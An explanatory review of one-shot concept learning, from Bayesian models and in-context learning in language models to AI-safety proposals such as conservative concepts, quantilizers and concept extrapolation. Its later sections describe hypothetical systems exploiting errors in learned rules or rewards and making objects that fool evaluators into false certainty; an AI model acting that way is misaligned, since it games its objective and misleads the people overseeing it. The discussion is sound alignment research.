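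Omniglot later became a standard test for the meta-learning networks described earlier, but usually in an easier form. Researchers mixed characters from different alphabets, which tend to look less alike than characters from the same one, and added rotated characters as extra classes. Networks soon reached error rates of only a few per cent on these versions. The original challenge was to build one model that could do all five tasks as well as people. Networks made slower progress on drawing and inventing characters than on recognising them.

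### Letting a language model propose the rules

Strokes can describe handwritten characters but not number concepts, so each new kind of concept seems to need its own primitives. A more general language can describe more concepts, but makes the right one harder to find. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) tries to avoid this trade-off by writing hypotheses in English and using a language model to suggest them. For Tenenbaum's number game, the system works in four steps.

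1. Codex, an OpenAI model that is now long outdated, reads the example numbers and suggests up to 100 rules, such as "the number is a power of two".
2. Codex translates each rule into a short Python program. Running it on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the rule's extension.
3. The system weights each rule C by its prior probability and by the likelihood of the examples. For one example x, the likelihood is (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if the rule includes x and ε/100 if it doesn't.
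4. The system averages over the suggested rules, as Tenenbaum's model averages over its hypotheses.

The likelihood follows the size principle, with a small allowance, ε, for examples that don't fit the rule. If ε is 0.1 and the example is 16, the six powers of two from 2 to 64 give a likelihood of 0.151, the 50 even numbers give 0.019, and the odd numbers give 0.001. A bad suggestion from the language model therefore has little effect, as long as some of the others are good.

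Ellis tried two priors. The first is the probability that a small language model assigns to the rule's wording. The second converts the rule into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and gives each number an adjustable weight. He chose these weights to make the system's answers match people's as closely as possible, so the system learned which rules people consider plausible.

The first prior already matched people's answers fairly well with 50 to 100 suggestions, and the fitted prior matched them very closely. Ellis tested each prediction on judgements he had left out of the fitting. But the fitted and held-out judgements came from the same eight people and few sets of examples, and he adjusted about 400 parameters to match a few hundred average ratings. The close match is good evidence that the system can represent people's preferences, but weaker evidence that it would predict their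 answers to a new set of numbers.

Results were much worse when the language model suggested rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to find good ones by chance. They were also worse when it wrote rules directly in Python instead of English, even with a fitted prior. DreamCoder, which builds programs from supplied number operations, matched people less well despite considering about 10,000 rules. Replacing Codex with LLaMA 2, an open and presumably weaker model, made the suggestions worse, but taking more of them almost made up for it.

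When Ellis asked GPT-4 directly whether each number belonged, its answers differed greatly from people's, as o1-mini's did in Bazigaran and Sohn's experiment. Both models are old, but the results support separating the task of suggesting concepts from the task of judging which numbers belong. A language model can be good at suggesting "powers of two" without assigning sensible probabilities to 32 and 64.

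Ellis also tested the system on 112 logical concepts that people had learned by judging small groups of shapes and getting feedback. The feedback gave people negative examples, which made the problem easier than learning from a single dax. With the fitted prior, the system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. It fit the answers somewhat better than a conventional program-learning system that had 28 primitives chosen for these concepts and generated about a billion suggestions.

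He then added two concepts that nobody had planned for, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". Sixteen new participants learned them quickly, and so did his system. The system needed two batches of shapes for the first concept and four for the second, while people needed three for the second. The conventional system could never learn either concept, because its 28 primitives couldn't express them. Utgoff and Mitchell had described this difficulty four decades earlier, and using English largely avoids it here.

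English is still a set of supplied primitives, though a very large one. It has short expressions for "even" and "least common" but none for "rue". The instructions to Codex also included four sample rules, among them "the number is even" and "the number is a power of 3". The number game appears in well-known textbooks, so Codex's training data may have included discussions of it. After one example, the size principle still leaves several rules plausible, so the system's answer depends heavily on which rules the language model generates and on their prior probabilities.

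## Large models that learn from an example in the prompt

Ellis used a language model only to suggest rules. A user can also skip the separate Bayesian step, describe the dax in the *prompt* (the text or pictures that a model receives), and ask the model whether another object is a dax. This approach uses *in-context learning*, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with *in-weights learning*, in which training adjusts the weights.

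The logistic regression described earlier learned by changing its weights, starting from zero, but a language model doesn't change its weights when it reads about the dax. The example affects its answer as any earlier words in the prompt would, and the model keeps nothing from it once the prompt is gone. If the model prefers "round" to "round or blue", the preference must come from the rest of the prompt or from earlier training, which is mostly *pretraining* on a huge collection of text and often pictures.

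### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and it isn't obvious why this should teach them to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that it does because documents are coherent. A biography stays a biography from beginning to end, so a model that has worked out what kind of document it is reading can predict the later words better. The examples in a prompt also have something in common, and the model can infer it in the same way. If c stands for the possible hidden concepts, an ideal predictor would use

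p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | c, prompt) p(c | prompt),

where the sum runs over every c. This is the averaging that Tenenbaum's model does, except that nobody writes down the hypotheses or their priors. Both depend on what the pretraining data contained.

Suppose a model's training texts introduced many new words for objects, 80% of which named a shape and 20% a colour. If the prompt then calls a round, red object a "dax", an ideal predictor gives a round, blue object an 80% chance of being a dax and a square, red one a 20% chance. If the prompt adds a round, blue dax, the chance for round, blue objects rises to 100%, and neither example changes the model's weights.

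Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, a small artificial dataset generated from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that produce a sequence by moving between unseen states). They trained transformers, the design behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Both learned in context. Larger models learned in context better than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training data equally well. The order of the examples also affected performance, and sometimes a model did better with no examples than with a few.

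Later work mostly supports the Bayesian account in settings where researchers can calculate the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that the gap between a transformer's predictions and the ideal ones generally shrank as the number of pretraining prompts grew and as the prompts got longer. Those prompts held 5 to 15 examples, so the result is little evidence of how close a model gets after one.

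*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes a second account, in which a transformer's layers imitate a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and treats it as complementary to the first. Both accounts can be right, since Marinescu and colleagues' network closely matched a Bayesian model by taking gradient steps from well-chosen starting weights.

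The Bayesian account also explains when in-context learning should fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can be very efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions of its pretraining mixture. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), earlier theoretical work focused on test tasks drawn from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. Baxter made the same assumption about environments.

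Nobody knows exactly what that distribution was for a large language model. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this lack of knowledge and control a major challenge, and proposes training models to infer the prior from other datasets in the same prompt. In the toy world, a user could list several other words, each with two objects of the same shape, before introducing the dax. The earlier words would teach the model an overhypothesis, as the named toys did for Smith and colleagues' 17-month-olds, but within a single prompt.

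### Why ordinary text encourages it

A model could instead memorise facts in its weights and ignore the examples in its prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) examined what determines which strategy a model uses. A transformer received eight Omniglot characters with their labels and had to label a ninth. In *bursty* sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared several times among the eight, so the transformer could find the label in the prompt. It could also use a label memorised during training. Tests on characters absent from training distinguished the two strategies, because the transformer had no memorised labels for them.

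In-context learning emerged when the training data were bursty, meaning that items appeared in clusters, and included many rare classes. It was stronger when the same item could have different labels in different sequences. Ordinary text has all of these properties. A rare surname may occur ten times in one article and in almost no others, so a model gets little chance to store facts about it, but the first mention helps to predict the rest. Predicting the second occurrence of a rare word is therefore practice in learning from one example. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) argues that video has these properties too.

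In the first experiments, networks that learned in context were worse at learning in their weights, and vice versa. A skewed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones, let one network do both. Recurrent networks never learned in context from data of this natural kind, although Xie and colleagues' LSTMs did on GINC. Learning in context can therefore depend on the network's design as well as its training data.

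### Recognising a familiar concept from its members

Most prompts with examples require much less than learning a new concept. If a list begins with "Austin, Dallas, Houston", a model that continues with "San Antonio" only has to work out which of its existing categories the list came from. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) studied how models do this. They gave five small models lists of four words from categories such as birds, prime numbers and good personal qualities, with no negative examples. In every model, the list raised the probability of other members of the category more than that of non-members.

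They then looked inside the models for a simple procedure that could produce this result.

1. Represent each word by the list of numbers that the model uses for it out of context.
2. Average the four lists.
3. Multiply the average by a matrix A, which strengthens some features and weakens others. The same A serves for every category.

The third step predicted how the model's internal state changed in response to the list. For new lists, in most layers of the network, it reached more than 80% of the highest score possible for any method that ignores word order. It also worked for whole categories that Lepori and colleagues had left out when they fitted A. A more flexible method, which could weight the features differently for each list, did no better. So the models seem to have learned in advance an overhypothesis, stored in their weights, about which features tend to matter when words have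 something in common.

Averaging several examples cancels out the attributes that vary between them. If we code the dax's attributes as 1 and the alternatives as −1, the original dax is (1, 1, 1, 1) and a round, red, rough, large one is (1, 1, −1, −1). Their average is (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves only "round" and "red". With a single dax, nothing cancels, so which attributes count depends only on the matrix, and the model's answer follows entirely from what it learned in pretraining. Lepori and colleagues also caution that their categories were familiar, and that the result may not extend to concepts made up on the spot.

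### Language models in the number game

The number game has no pictures for a model to misread, and there is plenty of human data on it. Bazigaran and Sohn used 255 sets of one to four example numbers and asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. As described earlier, when o1-mini saw only one example, it hardly went beyond it. To find the cause, they compared its answers with those of several Bayesian models, using a divergence measure where 0 means identical answers.

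Of the simplified models, the one that always chooses the smallest hypothesis that fits matched o1-mini best, with a divergence of 0.42, and people worst, with 0.66. The one that gives every fitting hypothesis the same likelihood, but still averages over them, matched people best, with 0.33, and o1-mini worst, with 0.65. The smallest hypothesis that fits a single number is the interval containing just that number, which explains why o1-mini did not generalize beyond its example. Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, whose generalizations were weaker and less systematic. All of these language models are old now, and the instructions pushed them towards answering only yes or no.

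*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models narrow their interpretation as similar examples accumulate. It gave five models, including GPT-4o, the number game and a version with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston could be examples of cities in Texas or in the United States. When asked a plain question, the models showed no strong sign of this narrowing. Gaps in their knowledge of the numbers and cities didn't explain the result.

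The effect began to appear when the prompt listed the properties of each example and of the number in question, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. GPT-4o then matched people's behaviour in the number game almost perfectly. It could apparently evaluate the candidate rules when the prompt supplied them, but didn't do so otherwise. The list also gave the model a vocabulary for the rules, which is much of what a learner with one example lacks.

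More recent models can make the opposite mistake. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 psychology experiments. In one trial, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Two of 11 people said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten of their runs, reasoning that all the numbers were odd. People seem to have considered the range of the examples as well. This is reasonable because, before accounting for priors, three random draws favour "between 15 and 39", which has 25 members, over "odd", which has 50, by eight to one.

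This trial isn't typical, because Wu and colleagues picked it for the clear disagreement between the models and people. It also has three examples instead of one. Over all the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% for a comparison between groups of people. Ten runs of one model also aren't equivalent to answers from ten people. Repeated runs of Claude Opus showed 10% of the human variation, and those of GPT-5.2 showed 72%. A model that answers "yes" in all ten runs may still be quite uncertain.

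Earlier models also showed a bias toward short rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave several models labelled examples of made-up number words such as "bnik", and found that they did better when the concept had a shorter logical description. This bias helps when the intended rule is short, but a single example number fits many short rules, so the bias may not pick out the right one.

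### A new word for one picture

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the dax problem, and it uses pictures. The researchers showed a model one picture of an object and gave the object a made-up name. They then showed it a picture of a changed version of the object and asked how strongly it agreed that both pictures could have that name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The model saw no other objects and no negative examples.

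The researchers used 90 objects. A third were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich"; a third combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster; and a third resembled nothing that exists. They used an image generator and ordinary editing tools to alter each object in 11 ways, in up to 20 increasing steps. Thirty people rated 800 pairs of pictures under the same instructions, with three ratings per pair.

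The models' ratings largely matched people's on which changes matter. Adding parts, removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour mattered little. The rank correlations between people's and models' ratings ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, so these models have something like the shape bias. But the models rated changed objects much higher than people did. Halfway through the 20 steps, people's average ratings for objects with missing parts or deformed shapes had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

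This is partly a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. Tür and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs in which the two pictures showed completely different objects, so no interpretation of a new word could justify applying it to both. The model's most common rating was 3, but in 30% of cases it gave a 6, which meant that both could have the same name.

Another task in the study compared new concepts with familiar ones. The models saw the labelled picture among four others with captions, then had to name the changed object themselves. They used the made-up word most often for entirely new objects and least often for familiar ones, where GPT-4o Mini in particular preferred the ordinary name. Already having a word for an object, such as a chair, therefore made it harder for the models to learn a new one.

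By the last step, people rated the new objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models rated both nearly the same. People know from experience how much a chair can change and still be a chair. They have no such knowledge about a new object, and they became more cautious.

These results are limited because the five models were small or already dated in June 2026, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 100 edited pictures that the researchers checked, 18 were noisy or otherwise unsuitable. Human data for a harder test already exist. In Lewis and Frank's experiments, 520 people made 172,800 separate decisions about which pictures a new word covers, according to *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*. Giving current models the same single Dalmatian and the same 24 pictures would show whether they judge how broadly a word applies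 as people do.

### Puzzles that provide non-members

Other well-known tests of rule learning give the learner negative examples, or let it find them. In Peter Wason's 1960 game, players hear that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, then propose other triples and hear whether each one fits. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and try triples like 8, 10, 12, which always fit. The rule is "any increasing numbers", so to discover the mistake, a player with the narrower guess has to try a triple that breaks that guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

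*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tests language models on a version of the game that uses word meanings, where the hidden rule is broader than the first example suggests. Models have done badly at this kind of game. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 50 problems on which no model succeeded more than 26% of the time.

In a *Bongard problem*, the solver sees six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't, and has to find the rule. *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of the 100 original problems by the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, Claude solved 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved 25 each. The paper calls these results surprisingly low compared with human abilities. All four models are long outdated.

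A model can also get a Bongard problem wrong because it misreads the pictures. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model can sort the pictures when told the rule and whether it can find the rule itself. Even a perfect score on the second test would not show that a model can solve the dax problem, because each Bongard problem includes six non-members that show where the concept ends.

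### What the ARC scores measure

The ARC-AGI tests are the clearest measure of how quickly models have improved at learning rules from a few demonstrations. Each task in the first two versions shows pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the score for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's own table gives the score for GPT-6 Astra.

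| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |

These results are strong evidence that large models can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. But the tasks are much easier to get right than the dax problem.

The demonstrations in an ARC-AGI 1 task carry far more information than the label "dax", which rules out only half of all concepts. A task usually has two to six demonstrations, and the grids use ten colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). A 10-by-10 output grid is therefore one of 10^100 possibilities, so a wrong rule will rarely produce it by accident.

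The designers also build each task to have one intended rule that people can find. A model that favors roughly the rules people find natural will do well, and nobody has to choose between natural rules that disagree. If the only example is a Dalmatian, however, "Dalmatian" and "dog" are both natural, and a test could count either as correct.

A solver can pass an ARC-AGI-2 task while misjudging how broadly the rule applies, because it only has to produce an output grid. Suppose every demonstration moves a blue square to the bottom of the grid. The rule could apply to blue squares, all squares or all objects, but these give the same answer if the only object in the test grid is a blue square.

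The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the third version, in which a model explores small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. This is a harder test of exploration, but the player can try an action and see it fail, which provides negative evidence that a learner shown only one dax lacks.

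### Solved, or moved into pretraining?

Large models give sensible answers to people who show them one example, arguably because the learning happened in pretraining and the example only selects from what the model had already learned. On this view, large models have not solved the problem of learning from one example.

Every learner, including an adult who hears "fep" once, needs a bias from somewhere other than the example, so the reply is an accurate description but a weak objection by itself.

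The evidence is mixed on how well such a bias carries over from one set of tasks to another. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters on ARC data alone, using a design that preserves the layout of the grids. The company reports that the network, allowed two answers per task, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

Broad pretraining lets models handle a much wider range of tasks, though possibly with similar limits. The Decoder reports an independent test of Claude Opus 5 on private puzzle games. The model stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who developed the test, thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although the test can't show what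 data Anthropic used.

It is therefore more accurate to say that the problem has moved into pretraining, which is progress. A user no longer has to list hypotheses or choose a prior, but can't inspect the prior either. In the closest test, which used new objects and made-up names, the models identified roughly which attributes matter but placed the category's boundary poorly. Newer models may well do better. Yet even a model that extended "fep" from one Dalmatian to other dogs, as the adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study usually did, would be wrong if the speaker meant only Dalmatians.

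## Narrow rules for systems that act on a concept

A rule that is slightly too broad causes occasional mistakes when a learner uses it to sort objects people bring, but it can fail every time when a system uses it to search for or build something. Suppose "dax" means "round and red", the learner's rule is "round", and 95% of the round objects people bring are red. The learner is right about 95% of the objects it accepts. Now suppose a factory uses the same rule to make daxes as cheaply as possible, and blue paint costs less than red. The factory makes only round, blue objects, none of which are daxes.

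The objects people bring resemble the examples the learner trained on, but the cheapest object to make that satisfies the rule may be nothing like them. Policies exploit errors in learned rewards for the same reason. In a research agenda on AI safety, Taylor (2016) quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system that optimises some variables will often set the others to extreme values, even if people care about them. For example, a system trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap and its rule doesn't restrict size.

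More examples may not fix this. A contributor to *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines showing an AI with superhuman engineering ability millions of good burritos, along with millions of bad burritos and other objects, then asking it to build something more like the good ones. The contributor expects this to fail because even millions of examples can't cover most of what such a system could build.

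### Conservative concepts

In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky proposes that systems that act on a concept use a *conservative concept*, a simple rule that covers the positive examples and includes as little else as possible. In his example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 are members of an unknown concept, 4, 14 and 28 are not, and four rules fit all seven labels.

| Rule | Number of members | Yudkowsky's assessment |
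|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinite | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Conservative but not simple |

If a system searches for the largest member, the first rule sets no upper limit, while the other three limit it to 19.

The size principle also favours small concepts, but it does so to infer what the speaker meant, whereas a conservative concept is kept small as a precaution. A learner can believe that "odd numbers" is the most likely meaning and still keep to numbers between 3 and 19, because producing a non-member would be worse than missing some members.

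Yudkowsky applies the idea to making a burrito that is safe to eat. A system shown poisoned burritos as negative examples might learn to avoid botulinum toxin but still use ricin, and one that has learned to avoid both might use radioactive iodine. A narrow rule based on harmless burritos could exclude poisons nobody thought of. The rule must also be simple, because a list of the exact molecules in each example would exclude every new burrito. He wants the rule to apply to the burrito itself and not to its picture, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. He also suggests *conservative planning*, in which the system prefers usual methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and flags unusual steps for a person to check.

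In the comments, a reader asks whether this is just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replies that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the system has to stay very close to them. Penalising false positives in the training data also wouldn't work when the data contains only one dax and no labelled non-members, so the penalty has to apply to everything the rule accepts.

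Suppose a rule's total penalty is one point for each attribute it mentions, plus six points times the share of the 16 objects it accepts. The totals are then as follows.

| Attributes in the rule | Objects accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.375 |

The six rules that mention two attributes tie for the best score, including "round and red" and "smooth and small". With a penalty of 20 points, the best rule is "only the example", which Find-S also returns. With a penalty of one point, it is "everything". A single dax gives no reason to prefer any of these penalties.

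Yudkowsky also worries that a powerful enough search could find a dangerous object even within a narrow concept. Taylor's agenda questions whether there is a natural category of rules that match our intuitions about caution without being the smallest or simplest possible.

### Bits of unnaturalness

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor replaces the yes-or-no rule with a probability distribution b over possible burritos, which the system learns from example burritos. The system can make only the burritos in a feasible set f, so it could draw from b and keep only feasible ones. But if every burrito in f contains something harmful, the system will make a harmful one, however improbable such burritos are under b.

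Taylor therefore measures how far the system departs from b. The *bits of unnaturalness* of f are

u = −log₂ P_b(f),

where P_b(f) is the probability that a burrito drawn from b is feasible. If half of them are, u is 1, and if one in 1,024 is, u is 10. More generally, if the system makes burritos according to some distribution d, then u is the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of d(x)/b(x) for any burrito x. This limits the expected harm.

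1. By definition, d(x) is at most 2^u × b(x) for every burrito x.
2. Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which can't be negative. Then d(x)c(x) is at most 2^u × b(x)c(x).
3. Adding this up over all burritos shows that the expected cost under d is at most 2^u times the expected cost under b.

With 20 bits, the multiplier is 2^20, or about a million. If one in a billion burritos drawn from b would kill someone, the system's burrito has at most about a 0.1% chance of doing so. At one in ten million, the bound rises to about 10%, and at one in a million it guarantees nothing. A limit of 20 bits is safe only if disasters are much rarer than one in a million under b, and people can't check this from a few examples.

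Taylor's agenda describes a related method, the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of possible actions. This departs from the starting distribution by about 6.6 bits, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. The main difficulty is finding a starting distribution that is safe to draw from and whose best 1% is likely to accomplish the task.

The system cannot estimate the spread of b from one example. Suppose each attribute of a dax independently differs from the example with probability s.

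| Value of s | Bits for making an object that differs only in colour | Bits for making the dax's exact opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 6.7 | 26.6 |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

Under a limit of 20 bits, the first distribution allows all 16 objects, the second excludes only the exact opposite of the example, and the third, which fits the single dax best, allows only copies of the example.

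Taylor raises several objections to her own proposal. Every new way of making burritos produces some that were improbable under the old methods, and most of these are harmless, so a strict limit could leave the system unable to make anything new. A burrito might also change the course of history for better or worse. Good and bad effects may balance under b, but one bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half of the burritos with good effects.

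Repeated sampling is a bigger problem. The bits add up across independent draws, so ten burritos with two bits each have 20 bits together. If each burrito causes harm separately, the total expected harm still rises by a factor of at most four. But some harms depend on the combination, and Taylor worries that many burritos together could reveal most of d, which might contain a dangerous message. She suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that produces d can be.

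She also considers using the size principle, but rejects it because its sampling assumption seems too strong.

### The radioactive burrito

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a case in which the measure ranks the wrong burritos higher. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in food, so every example burrito is slightly radioactive, and the system learns this as a feature of burritos. By the time the system has to make a burrito, the extra radiation has faded. No ordinary burrito fits b any more, and the unnaturalness of the feasible set is infinite.

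Someone might then give the system more options. If bits of tin foil sometimes got into the examples, b allows some variation in metal content. A burrito full of tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon would have the right level of radioactivity, and its metal content would be unusual but not impossible. Adding such burritos to the feasible set therefore makes the set *less* unnatural.

Taylor replied that burritos containing nanomachines would surely be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed and conceded that he might have chosen a better example, but pointed out that b rules out normal burritos completely and only makes these ones improbable. Taylor's reply is a good defence of a strict limit. If b gives the burritos with nanomachines a probability of 10^−30, they have about 100 bits, and a 20-bit limit would stop the system from making either kind. But if its owners kept relaxing the limit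 until the system made a burrito, that burrito would contain nanomachines.

The problem is worst with a single example, because the system has no others to compare it with. Any feature of the example could be essential or, like the radioactivity, accidental.

### Is "definitely a burrito" enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggests a more direct approach. The system keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and makes the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the thing that scores highest on one definition. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this would keep the system close to the examples. If the good burritos were fresh and the bad ones stale, the system might remove every trace of staleness and make a burrito far fresher than normal. It might also make a strange object whose appearance makes people wrongly certain that it is a burrito.

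In another comment, Christiano says he feels hopeless about the case where people hope that the system will extend "burrito" to new objects as they intended. If "burrito" instead means whatever an evaluation process that people can run would accept, he sees no need for special work on conservative concepts, because a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it to earn high rewards.

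Yudkowsky replies that the evaluator might miss a poison its builders didn't know about. Christiano thinks the answer depends on how powerful the evaluator must be. If it checks only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each one as the producer does and still increase the total computation by only half. He admits that getting a reliable judgement from the evaluator is an unsolved problem.

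Christiano's argument is strong when there is a good evaluator, but a learner with one dax and nobody to ask is in his first case. In that case, his method and the narrowest rule give the same answer. Every rule that fits the dax accepts the dax, so the object most likely to be a dax is an exact copy of it. A reader of Taylor's post notes that if the one example is a burrito, making an exact copy would itself require the nanotechnology that people wanted to avoid.

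### Extending a concept to new cases

A narrow rule rejects unfamiliar objects even if people would accept them. *Concept extrapolation* is the attempt to decide what the concept should mean for such objects. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines it as extending a concept or learned feature beyond its original scope. Extrapolation is needed because of *model splintering*, when the features behind a concept stop working as they did before.

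In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". The word and the expression always agree, so the system can use either. When an unsmiling face appears with the word "happy", the two conflict. His group's benchmark then requires the system to generate several candidate concepts instead of settling on one.

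Unlabelled data can show which candidates matter. In another of his examples, each picture has two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every piece of every curve would separate the pictures equally well. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one would show the system that the two can vary separately.

Suppose the learner in the toy world has seen only round, red objects and square, blue ones. "Round" and "red" describe the same objects until a round, blue one appears. A conservative learner would require both attributes, while concept extrapolation would keep "round" and "red" as separate candidates. If the learner has seen all 16 objects without labels, it knows that every attribute can vary separately. All 16 conjunctions that fit the dax are then candidates, and unlabelled data can't narrow them down.

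Armstrong says no theory shows that extrapolation must work or must fail, and he considers its difficulty mainly an experimental question. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for one class of models, which can extend a concept to unseen attributes only under assumptions that connect those attributes to the observed ones.

### Asking when the rules disagree

Taylor's agenda suggests that a conservative concept could consist of the objects that are unambiguously members. A *knows what it knows* (KWIK) learner, like the cautious learner described earlier, answers only when all its hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it asks a person for the label. The agenda illustrates this with a parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were in sunny pictures and all the American ones in cloudy pictures, and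 the network had learned to detect only brightness. A KWIK learner that considered both tank type and brightness as possible rules would have asked for the label of an American tank in the sun.

Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions. One condition is that a correct hypothesis is among those it considers. According to the agenda, efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

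After seeing one dax, a KWIK learner has to ask about every other object. It could ask about fewer if it tolerated some risk of error. For example, a learner could use the size principle with equal priors for the conjunctions and reject any object with less than a 5% chance of being a dax. It could then reject the five objects that differ from the first dax in three or four attributes, but it would still have to ask about the other ten, though answers about some of these would also settle others.

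Asking about the rule can save more effort than asking about an object. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a person who notices several possible categories and asks which one the speaker meant. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a system that asks multiple-choice questions of this kind. In the paper's example, Alice wants to blur everyone in her photographs except herself, and provides one edited picture. The picture also fits the rules "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". Socrates describes a scene in which these rules give different results and asks who should stay unblurred.

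The system looks for questions that are easy to understand and that eliminate many candidates whatever the answer. For the dax, it could ask whether only shape matters, only colour does, both do or neither does. Each answer eliminates 12 of the 16 conjunctions, and a similar question about texture and size then identifies the rule. Socrates found the intended program in every test, while earlier methods that asked people to label examples failed on up to 36% of the tasks. These results depend on the intended program being among the candidates.

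A system can also use demonstrations to decide what to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot uses the variation in each feature across demonstrations to identify features that the demonstrator may not have attended to, then asks for more demonstrations that focus on them. It cannot measure this variation from a single demonstration.

### Do language models ask?

Older language models rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they simply had to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

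The models also gave too little weight to ambiguity of scope, which is most like the choice between "Dalmatian" and "dog". For example, the answer to a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could be a continent, a front or a single battle. People often gave scope as the reason a question was ambiguous, but the models did so much less often.

Not asking isn't always a mistake. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask about ambiguous language either, and that when they do, they have often already acted and are checking that they did the right thing. Models designed for reasoning asked more often than others, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. The benchmark counts asking for clarification or presenting several perspectives as a suitable response to an underspecified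 request.

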